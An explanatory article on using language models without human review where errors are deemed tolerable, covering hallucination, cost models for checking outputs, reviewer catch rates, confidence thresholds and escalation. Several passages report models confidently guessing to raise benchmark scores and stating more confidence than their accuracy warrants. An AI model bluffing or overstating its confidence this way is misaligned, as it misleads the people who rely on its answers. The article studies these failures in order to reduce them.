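# Language models used without human review where errors are tolerable, and the ethical objections

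## What unreviewed use is and when an error counts as tolerable

Organisations now let language models label documents, translate web pages, summarise reviews, answer customers and operate software without anyone reading each result first. Use is unreviewed when a model's output takes effect before a person has checked that particular output. Some writers call this "unsupervised" use, but that word also names a way of training models. Even if a company tests a model on a thousand old emails before launch and finds it excellent, the reply it sends to the next customer is still unreviewed if nobody checks it first.

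The usual argument for using a model without review is that an occasional mistake costs less than paying someone to find it. An error is tolerable when its expected cost to everyone it affects is lower than the cost of preventing it, so a two-dollar mistake is intolerable if a one-dollar check would have stopped it. The deployer (the organisation that uses the model, as distinct from the developer that trained it) can easily underestimate the expected cost, because its accounts leave out many of the people affected. Critics raise this objection, and they also ask who is responsible for the harm, whether something is lost even when the output is correct, and how minor uses turn into serious ones.

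### Why the errors are fluent and hard to spot

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far, and produces its output by picking one piece after another. Its developer first fits it to an enormous body of writing (pretraining), then adjusts it towards answers that people or automatic tests score highly (post-training). Neither stage adds a separate store of checked facts, so false sentences come out in the same confident prose as true ones. Fluent output that states something false or unsupported as fact is usually called hallucination.

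In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and requested an answer only if it was known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation goes by way of an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Take a pile that is half true statements and half random falsehoods, and use the model itself as the sorter, passing any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. Then

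$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_sort is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, |V|/|E| is the number of possible valid statements over the number of possible errors, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays the fraction is tiny, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. No pattern separates the true dates from the false, so the sorting goes badly and the model has to err. Spelling does have a pattern, and models rarely misspell. If a fifth of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least a fifth of them.

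Post-training could correct this by rewarding models for declining to answer when their confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly does not, because the main benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

Researchers disagree about how far better training can reduce hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses this account alongside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. It also cites evidence pointing the other way, that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. For a deployer, an error rate (the share of outputs that are wrong) is meaningful only for a stated kind of input, because the same model may be nearly faultless on one task and poor on another.

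Fluency also makes errors harder for readers to notice. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers grew more plausible and better phrased. So a human check is probably less effective than it looks, and an error that nobody checked for may go unnoticed for a long time.

### Degrees of supervision

A hotel that uses a model to answer guests' emails could have a clerk read every draft before sending it, which is the strictest arrangement. It could instead hold each reply for ten minutes, during which the clerk may cancel it. It could also send replies immediately and have a manager read a random fifty from the previous week, an audit sample used to estimate the error rate afterward. Or it could do none of this and wait for complaints.

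The hotel is sure to avoid unreviewed use only if the clerk reads every draft. The ten-minute hold also counts as having a "human in the loop", since people use that term whenever a person approves an output or can stop it before it takes effect. But if the clerk is busy at the front desk for those ten minutes, the reply goes out unread. The audit sample lets the manager find out that the model keeps inventing a swimming pool, which helps next month's guests but not those who have already relied on the false reply.

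Researchers have built finer scales for agents, which are models equipped with tools that let them take actions such as running code or sending messages. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or reaches a point where the user asked to be consulted, and the rest of its work is unreviewed. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. Even an approver's review can be unreliable, because keeping users attentive enough to give meaningful approvals remains an open problem.

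There is pressure towards looser human review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends a mix of approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review, depending on how risky and reversible the action is, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

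The loosest degree already has examples. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places two research systems at the observer level, Voyager (which plays Minecraft) and The AI Scientist (which runs experiments and writes them up). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but it counts only systems able to perform all tasks without oversight. Unreviewed use requires far less autonomy than either paper describes. For example, people leave a model running all day to sort emails into folders, which takes hardly any autonomy.

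Much unreviewed use does not result from any policy. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted output without checking it. Both figures are self-reported and don't measure the share of outputs that went unchecked. Still, an employer that requires staff to check everything should not assume that they do.

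### Four reasons for letting an error pass

Defenders of unreviewed use tend to give one of four reasons, often without separating them, and each fails under different conditions.

One reason an error can be tolerable is that truth does not matter to the task. If a parent asks for a bedtime story about a hedgehog who runs a bakery, the story doesn't have to match the facts about hedgehogs, so strictly speaking there is no factual error to tolerate.

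In other cases the output should be correct, but an error usually does little harm. If a model sorting a shop's email puts a delivery question in the returns folder, someone spends a minute forwarding it. The relevant measure is the loss per error, which is the average harm done by one wrong output. That average has to include rare, serious cases, such as an email about a heater that caught fire sitting in the wrong folder over a weekend.

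Errors can also be tolerable when somebody can undo them. If a model moves old newsletters from an inbox to a bin that empties after thirty days, the owner can restore any of them before then. This depends on the owner noticing the mistake in time, so it suits obvious errors much better than plausible ones.

Finally, errors may cancel out in a total. Suppose a hotel chain has a model mark 10,000 guest reviews as pleased or displeased, and 6,000 of the guests really were pleased. If the model mislabels 5% of each kind, it gets 300 pleased reviews and 200 displeased ones wrong, and the chain's figure for pleased guests is 59% instead of 60%. But if all 500 mistakes are sarcastic complaints that the model labelled as praise, the figure is 65%. The errors are therefore tolerable only if they roughly cancel and nobody uses anything but the total. If the chain also uses the labels to send an apology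 to each displeased guest, those mislabelled as pleased won't get one, even if the total is accurate.

### How the idea became advice

The idea of choosing tasks to suit an imperfect machine is much older than ChatGPT. Church and Hovy (1993), in *Good applications for crummy Machine Translation*, suggested that finding a more appropriate application might matter more than improving the translation system. They drew this idea from the literature on evaluation, where success often seemed to depend on first choosing the right application.

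Days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2022) published *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*. They used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth, and argued that such a system could still be extremely useful for three kinds of task. These are tasks where the user can easily check the answer, such as debugging a program; tasks where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction; and tasks where the training data contain a source of truth, such as translation, since the web holds many pages in more than one language.

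Of these tasks, only fiction is a case for tolerating errors. Debugging is a case for review, which is easy because the programmer can run the code, and the argument for translation is that errors will be few. For many applications, Narayanan and Kapoor thought a failure rate of 10% was too high. A recent example at the time was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. With very little effort, users had posted thousands of wrong answers from ChatGPT. Because the answers were all in the right style, experts had to vet them before removing them, and within a week the company banned such answers. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life. They were wrong about that, but their division of tasks has lasted.

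In January 2023 Aleksandr Tiulkanov, a lawyer who works on AI and data policy, turned advice of this kind into a flowchart, "Is it safe to use ChatGPT for your task?" UNESCO reprinted it in a guide for higher education, and universities copied it widely. *AI basics*, a student guide at the Australian Catholic University, has the full wording. The first question is whether it matters that the output is true. If it doesn't, the chart ends there and ChatGPT is safe to use. If it does, the user must have the expertise to verify the output and be able and willing to take full legal and moral responsibility for missed inaccuracies. Use is unsafe unless both conditions are met, and even then the chart rates it only "possible to use", with an instruction to verify every word and sentence.

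The chart includes only the first of the four reasons for tolerating an error. It permits unreviewed use whenever truth does not matter and rules it out whenever truth matters, even if a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse. The shop would therefore have to check the folder of every email.

Some copies loosened the strict half by dropping the instruction to verify from the last box. In the versions from UA Data7, a data science group at the University of Arizona, and in Université Laval's *Est-ce que je peux utiliser un robot conversationnel?*, being able to check the output and accepting responsibility for it are enough for permission, even if the user never checks it. The original rule against unreviewed use on factual tasks now reads as allowing it.

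The lenient half was faulty from the start, because output can do harm even when its truth does not matter. A comic verse for a colleague's leaving card can insult the colleague. Narayanan and Kapoor warned of racist, sexist and biased output in the same passage that recommended entertainment as a use. An invented story about a real mayor misleads anyone who takes it for news, whatever its author intended. A machine-made song on a playlist takes a place that a musician might have had, even though its lyrics make no factual claims.

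People also misjudge whether truth matters. A 2023 column in Communications of the ACM said that language models had found good uses where "their trustworthiness does not matter", and listed entertainment, first drafts, provocation and discovering material from unfamiliar parts of the world. Entertainment fits well enough, but authors review first drafts when they revise them, and someone looking for material from elsewhere presumably wants material that people there actually wrote.

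Purgathofer criticized the chart in a February 2023 blog post. He wrote that its first question does not work for a song "in the style of Nick Cave" that ChatGPT had produced and the real Nick Cave disliked, because the song is neither true nor false, just (probably) bad. He also found "safe" ambiguous, since users give private information to a company with reasons to exploit it, and the workers who cleaned the training data risked their mental health for little money. He wondered whether anybody can take full responsibility for such text, though he agreed that nobody should use "an AI wrote it" as an excuse. He called the chart dangerously simplified. That seems right about the first question and about issues other than the output, but too harsh on the factual branch, where the chart is about as strict as a checklist can be. Some universities evidently saw the gaps. Royal Roads University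 warned its students that the chart does not cover every risk, and a Finnish chart, *Safe use of AI tools in a university environment* (2023), added types of data and compliance with European data protection law.

The linguist Emily Bender set the bar much higher. Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital that November, began from a choice: either only the form of the language matters and the content is unimportant, or somebody can vet the content thoroughly and efficiently. A good use must then meet all of these conditions too:

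- the fluency of the text would not mislead
- people can identify and filter out biased and hateful content
- the task does not require originality
- somebody manages the privacy of the data sent to the model
- the developer built the model with fair labour practices and without data theft.

Safe use also required documented training data, testing for the intended purpose on a version that will not change without notice, a clear label on the text, and a person or organisation accountable for it. The conditions about fluency and hateful content cover what Tiulkanov's first box leaves out. The condition about labour and data is different because lowering the error rate cannot satisfy it.

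Few uses meet these conditions. In an earlier talk, *ChatGP-why* (2023), Bender named four that might: a practice partner for language learners, characters in games, help with short pieces of writing, and searches for a forgotten word. She then asked whether even these were worth their environmental and social costs. She judged that a clinician could verify a generated description of test results but would not have the time, and that machine translation met none of the conditions.

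Bender disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about translation. They recommended using a model for it because the model should mostly get it right, whereas she rejected this use for clinicians because they cannot tell when a translation is wrong. They differ on whether a low error rate, measured in advance, can replace checking each output. Better models strengthen the case that it can, but Bender said of search that a system that is 95% accurate is arguably more dangerous than one that is 70% accurate, presumably because people stop looking for errors. Her criteria leave out what happens if the model isn't used. A doctor at three in the morning may have no interpreter to call, and a translation that nobody can check might still be better than gestures.

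In nearly all of this advice, the person who stands to save time decides whether an error matters. The shop decides for the owner of the burnt heater, and the people who pasted answers into Stack Overflow decided, in effect, for the experts who had to remove them. Under the definition of a tolerable error, the effects on everyone affected must be counted, but the definition doesn't specify who should do the counting.

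## Calculating whether a human check is worth its cost

Once a deployer has settled whose losses to count, the comparison takes a few lines of algebra. A model gets a share *p* of its outputs wrong, and each wrong output does harm worth *L* on average, so leaving the outputs unreviewed costs *pL* apiece. Paying a person to read each one adds a review cost *c*. The reviewer notices and corrects a share *d* of the errors (the catch rate) and misses the rest, so the total with review is

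$$c + p(1-d)L$$

This is less than *pL* only when

$$pdL > c$$

The left side is the harm that an average check prevents.

Suppose a shop uses a model to write product blurbs and messages telling customers whether they will get a refund. The model gets 3% of each wrong. A clerk who catches 70% of the errors costs $0.40 per text checked. If a bad blurb does $0.50 of harm on average, each check prevents about $0.01 of harm, so the shop should skip it. If a bad refund message does $50 of harm, each check prevents $1.05 and is worth paying for. With these figures, checking breaks even when the average error does about $19 of harm.

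The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed much the same rule for factory deliveries. Baudin (2017) describes it in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*. Deming divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective pieces was higher than this ratio, the factory should inspect every piece, and otherwise it should inspect none. This amounts to setting *d* at 1, which assumes that inspectors catch every defect. Papadakis, an inspection engineer writing in 1985, noted that the rule also assumes a stable process, with continuous monitoring and no batches from a period when the process was out of control. A shop's model can become less reliable when its developer updates it or when the shop starts selling a new type of product, such as garden furniture.

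Reviewing an output costs wages and delays everything waiting behind it. In the mathematical model of *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer checks fewer drafts when a backlog is more costly. *The Checking Problem* (2026) compares the cost of checking an output with the cost of producing it. A tool that copies fields out of documents can pay for itself even if someone checks everything, because checking a field is much cheaper than extracting it. When the work is mostly judgement, the checker has to redo nearly the whole job.

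Review can also use up most of the time that a model saves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI claimed when announcing it that frontier models could do such tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that the speedup for GPT-5 shrinks to between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 never made a mistake, so a deployer that wants anything like the hundredfold figure has to stop reviewing.

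To stop reviewing safely, the shop needs to know the error rate, *p*, and measuring it takes many checks. In the example, refund messages are worth reviewing as long as more than about 1.14% of them are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the shop would have to check about 260 messages and find no errors. For an error rate below one in 1,000, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) puts the number at about 2,995. That figure assumes the cases are independent, and a stack of invoices made from one supplier's template provides much less evidence than the same number of unrelated invoices.

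### Rare losses and other people's losses

The least reliable input is *L*, the average harm per bad blurb. Suppose one bad blurb in 10,000 costs $1 million, perhaps because it wrongly describes a cot mattress as safe for newborns. *L* then rises from $0.50 to $100.50. A check now prevents $2.11 of harm on average, so the shop should review every blurb.

A trial run would almost never reveal this. Among a thousand blurbs, the shop would find about thirty bad ones, with a 0.3% chance that any of them would lead to a million-dollar disaster. Review is worth its cost if more than about one bad blurb in 54,000 leads to such a disaster, or one in 1.8 million of all blurbs, which is also far too low a rate to measure. The shop has to estimate the risk by considering which products can injure someone and what a court might award.

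Using one average catch rate can also mislead. The clerk may catch 70% of the wrong colours and sizes but only 10% of the million-dollar mistakes, because these look like any other sentence about a mattress. A check then prevents about $0.31 of harm, which no longer covers its cost. The shop still expects to lose about $3 per blurb, so it should probably write its mattress blurbs another way.

Deployers also distort *L* because they tend to count their own losses first. Baudin finds no fault with the logic of Deming's formula, but he finds the cost of an accepted defect hard to assess because it is mostly damage to the company's reputation. Harm to a customer, such as a ruined weekend, affects that figure only if she complains or shops elsewhere.

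### Deciding case by case

The shop can choose to review only some of its refund messages. Suppose 900 in every 1,000 are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, while the other 100 concern disputed orders and have an error rate of 25.5%. The overall rate is still 3%. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $400 and prevents $1,050 of harm, a net gain of $650. Reviewing only the 100 disputed ones costs $40 and prevents about $890, a net gain of about $850.

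The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the general rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern-recognition systems. Such a system can "reject" a case, or decline to classify it, and should do so whenever its probability for the best answer is too low to justify the risk of error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, so the system should answer only when that probability is above 80%.

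For the shop, a rejected case goes to the clerk, and a text should go out unreviewed only if the model's confidence is above

$$1 - \frac{c}{dL}$$

The threshold is 98.9% for refund messages. For ordinary blurbs it is below zero, so even a blurb that is certain to be wrong isn't worth showing to the clerk, because the check costs $0.40 and prevents an average of $0.35 of harm.

If the clerk has time for only fifty texts a day, the clerk should check those with the largest expected saving, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves. The saving can be larger for a text with higher confidence, so a refund message at 97% should come before a blurb at 60%. The paper also counts false alarms, cases where the reviewer overrules a correct output.

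Deciding case by case which outputs a person should check requires calibrated confidence scores, so that about nine in ten of the outputs marked 90% are right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that calibrated scores for the small pieces of text a model produces do not automatically give a calibrated probability for the whole document. Raising the score an output needs to skip review also does not guarantee fewer errors among the outputs that still skip it.

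Kalai and colleagues, who blame persistent hallucination partly on scoring that rewards guessing, want benchmarks to include explicit thresholds. Each question would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1−*t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score from answering is

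$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer therefore loses one point at a threshold of 0.5, three at 0.75 (the paper prints two, a slip) and nine at 0.9. The threshold for the shop's refund messages would call for a penalty of more than 80.

Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds for benchmarks. That is reasonable for training a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but a deployer choosing the threshold *t* for real customers has to estimate *L*.

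Researchers have started to build on the proposal. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to give a confidence score with each answer, rewarding both correct answers and accurate scores. The system then withholds any answer that scores below *t*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) puts the threshold in the prompt, along with an example of a question to answer (the capital of France) and one to decline (which whole number an unspecified person privately chose yesterday). Deployers can use such thresholds to escalate doubtful cases to a person or a stronger system.

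### When no single decision matters much

These calculations assume a fixed model, but its developer or deployer may keep retraining it. In *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He wanted to isolate the research problem of finding a good training objective, but his definition also works as a test for whether a model can be used without review.

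In a low-stakes setting, continued retraining is enough because each mistake does little harm and none lasts long. If the shop's model describes garden furniture badly, the shop corrects some of the new blurbs, trains the model on them and loses only what the bad blurbs cost in the meantime. It doesn't have to anticipate which products will be difficult. The shop does need a sound way to score blurbs, since retraining towards a bad objective would make them worse.

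Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one output can make, *k* the delay before the model has learned from past decisions, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a model that behaves as intended, within a fixed multiple of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

When the number of decisions quadruples, the limit on the total shortfall then only doubles, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. Mathematicians can prove such bounds only for simpler kinds of training problem, but Christiano argues informally that neural networks should do about as well.

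His test is stricter than the review formula because it uses a maximum, ρ, where the formula uses an average, *L*. A shop fails the test if even one blurb could cause a million-dollar loss, however unlikely that is. It also fails if it never checks a sample of its blurbs, since it then has nothing to learn from. Many deployers also rent a model they can't retrain, though rewriting its instructions may have some of the same effect.

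Christiano did not think low stakes guaranteed safety. He wrote that even if every big change had to happen through thousands of small ones, a situation could still deteriorate through tiny changes that people could not understand.

### Reviewers who miss errors

A low catch rate weakens the case for review, just as a small loss does. Defenders of unreviewed use can point to evidence that catch rates are often low. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight and compared them with research on how people work with algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight that the policies require.

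Much of the difficulty comes from automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. Explanations of the output did not reliably help and sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

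Green's examples come from serious decisions. Police in London, using live facial recognition, judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges overruled their risk-assessment tools, but often to detain people the tools had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also reports a more favourable case, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

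This evidence predates today's language models and mostly concerns tools that produce a score or a match. A reviewer can at least compare a generated summary with its source, although fluent writing makes mistakes harder to notice. Few studies seem to have directly measured how often people catch language models' errors, and results from related tasks vary enormously. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted in a paper, a catch rate of about 1%. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and medicine, cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies a catch rate of about 88%. The review also reports that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the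 reader has to notice what is missing.

Reviewers' expectations also seem to matter. Lijo tested this in 2026 with an AI model as the reviewer, checking nine figures in each brief against company filings. When the reviewer was told the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When it was told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. People may behave differently, but if they don't, they will catch a smaller share of the errors when a model has a good reputation.

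Planners sometimes have to assume what share of errors reviewers will correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food-benefit payments, assumed that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. Reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors when the assumed rate was 60%, and 21 when it was 100%.

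Organisations can also raise the catch rate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also helps, but it gives up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

### Removing the reviewer or not using the model

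If a reviewer catches few errors, the review is probably a waste of money. That does not make the errors tolerable, because the loss without review, *pL*, does not depend on the catch rate. The formula leaves out the option of having a person do the job without the model.

Suppose a clerk who writes refund messages from scratch costs $3 per message and gets 1% of them wrong. Ignoring the small cost of running the model, the expected cost per message is:

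| Arrangement | If a wrong message costs $50 | If a wrong message costs $500 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model, no review | $1.50 | $15.00 |
| Model, reviewer catches 70% | $0.85 | $4.90 |
| Model, reviewer catches 20% | $1.60 | $12.40 |
| Clerk, no model | $3.50 | $8.00 |

If the only available reviewer catches 20% of errors and a wrong message costs $50, the shop does best to drop the review. If a wrong message costs $500, the review is worth its cost, since it prevents $3 of harm for $0.40, but the shop would do even better not to use the model. A weak reviewer is therefore a good reason to use the model without review only where the losses from doing so are already modest.

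Before government agencies use an algorithm, Green would require them to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. He rejects both simply abandoning oversight and banning government algorithms outright. If officials trust an algorithm only if people frequently overrule it, he argues, they should improve it, or stop using it if they can't. He worries that a nominal reviewer gives everyone a false sense of security about a system they might otherwise reject. Removing that reviewer could at least force an organisation to consider whether it would accept the model's errors unreviewed.

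A human check may also serve purposes other than catching errors. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, a course page, recommends asking how serious a mistake would be, whether someone can reverse it, whether the task requires accountability, and whether the output affects a person's rights or important opportunities. The first two answers can be included in *L*. Accountability and rights may justify keeping a person in charge even if that person rarely finds a mistake.

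The result in the table depends on the clerk's 1% as well as the model's 3%, so a deployer should measure both on the same task. Lijo proposes auditing finished work from people with and without the tool, with auditors who don't know whether the tool was used. If the tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. If people make fewer errors and work faster with the tool, there is no trade-off to calculate.

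Comparisons of models with human professionals are often less informative than they look. Patwardhan and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work, and models have improved since, but quality ratings don't show how often a model makes errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a comparison of ten replies to patients by GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model, with ten by doctors. It found no significant difference in accuracy, but a sample of twenty could easily miss one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that evaluators often rated AI replies as comparable to clinicians' or better, but in real pilots clinicians nearly always edited the drafts before sending them, and the time savings were inconsistent.

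A clerk and a model with the same error rate can cause different losses. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy gets her own messages wrong until a colleague corrects her, but a model that gets the policy wrong can repeat the error to every customer that day.

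## Keeping errors cheap when nobody reviews the output

A shop that stops reading its model's replies can still choose which ones the model sends. If the model handles 100,000 customer requests a month and gets 5% wrong, sending every reply means 5,000 errors.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

The shop could have the model escalate the 20% of tickets where it is least certain to staff instead of answering them. If only 2% of the other 80,000 replies are wrong, 1,600 errors go out unseen instead of 5,000. The other 3,400 errors are in the tickets sent to staff, who will miss some of them. Escalating a random 20% would have left 4,000 unseen errors, so most of the gain depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong.

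The shop can estimate that certainty from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, though many commercial developers don't reveal them. It can also ask for a confidence score with each answer, run the same ticket several times and see how often the answers agree, or show the model its answer and ask whether it is correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared methods on a small model, Qwen-7B, by withholding the least certain 20% of its answers to science questions. The error rate among the rest was 36.9% when average word probability decided which answers to withhold, and 27.1% when the model checked its own answers. On a second test, switching from word probability to self-checking lowered the error rate less, from 44.4% to 39.5%.

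To pick out the least certain fifth of tickets, the shop only needs scores that rank the tickets correctly. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that if answers with lower scores are never more reliable than answers with higher ones, withholding more of the lowest-scoring answers cannot raise the error rate of the rest. Calibration is a stronger property because it requires the scores themselves to be accurate. The shop needs it when comparing each score with a threshold calculated from costs, such as the 98.9% for refund messages.

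Models' stated confidence tends to exceed their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that on average they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions. When the models guessed a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. On easy science and reading tests, nearly all were underconfident. The scores are therefore least reliable on the difficult tickets that the shop most wants to catch.

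Some newer models do much better. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 12 or 13 percentage points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, against more than 40 for several earlier models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer, but five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's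 newest models and the kind of small, cheap model a shop might well choose for 100,000 tickets.

Even a fairly accurate model may report confidence scores that do little to help the shop sort its answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models answer 41 questions from a folder of financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, and 82.9% of them were right. Fable 5 reported at least 90% confidence in 97 answers. Its average confidence in those was 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the real gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy may be smaller.

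If a model is consistently overconfident, a deployer can compare its past confidence scores with whether its answers were right, then rescale the scores. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) surveys methods for doing this. Rescaling cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one if both have the same score. It may also fail on new material. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* fitted its correction to one set of trivia questions and could not guarantee that it would work on another.

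Some deployers tell the model to ask a person when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on this in *Act or Escalate?*, using records of human decisions such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked it to act or escalate to a person. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once that accuracy passed about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano needed 91%. Neither size nor architecture predicted a model's threshold.

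The researchers then tried to correct the thresholds. They treated a wrong action as four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Telling GPT-5-mini how bad each outcome was and letting it reason for longer raised its share of right decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training a small model on worked examples of the calculation brought its share to almost 100%, but this fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure and the model made one up. A shop is probably better off with a few lines of ordinary code that compare a tested score with a fixed threshold.

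Companies already use such systems. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes one that learned from staff accepting or overriding its suggestions. It now runs steps by itself only when its confidence is high and the action is low-risk. The triage agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) handed over more than 90% of the test cases that needed a person, but it may have missed nearly one in ten.

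Here too, deployers may count only their own losses when they set the threshold. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, estimates the cost of a missed error from the business a company loses when customers leave.

### Automatic checks and second models

Replies that clear the confidence threshold can go through automatic checks before they reach the customer. A program can confirm that a refund message names a real order and an amount no larger than the customer paid. If the model writes software, the shop can test the code. If a reply quotes the returns policy, a program can confirm that the sentence appears in the policy. These checks cost the shop little to run, and a program that looks up a price won't repeat the model's errors. But each check catches only the errors somebody thought to test for. A message can have the correct order number and a permitted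 amount and still offer the customer less than she is owed.

A real citation also doesn't show that the cited text supports the claim. While Sánchez was drafting the paper, Fable 5 produced accurate tables along with three unsupported statements about the study's design, all in the same confident tone. Sánchez therefore wants a "receipt" for every statement, a pointer that somebody else can follow to a specific place in a saved file. Receipts make checking quicker, but somebody still has to do it.

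Deployers often use a second model to check meaning without a person. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 1,600 unseen errors get past the code. A second model answers the same tickets, and the shop holds back every reply on which the two disagree. If the second model is wrong on 2% of tickets, and its errors are independent of the first model's, it will be wrong on about 20 of those 1,000, so at most about 20 errors would go out.

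Different models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on right answers. Pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the 71-model leaderboard, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, they also tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction.

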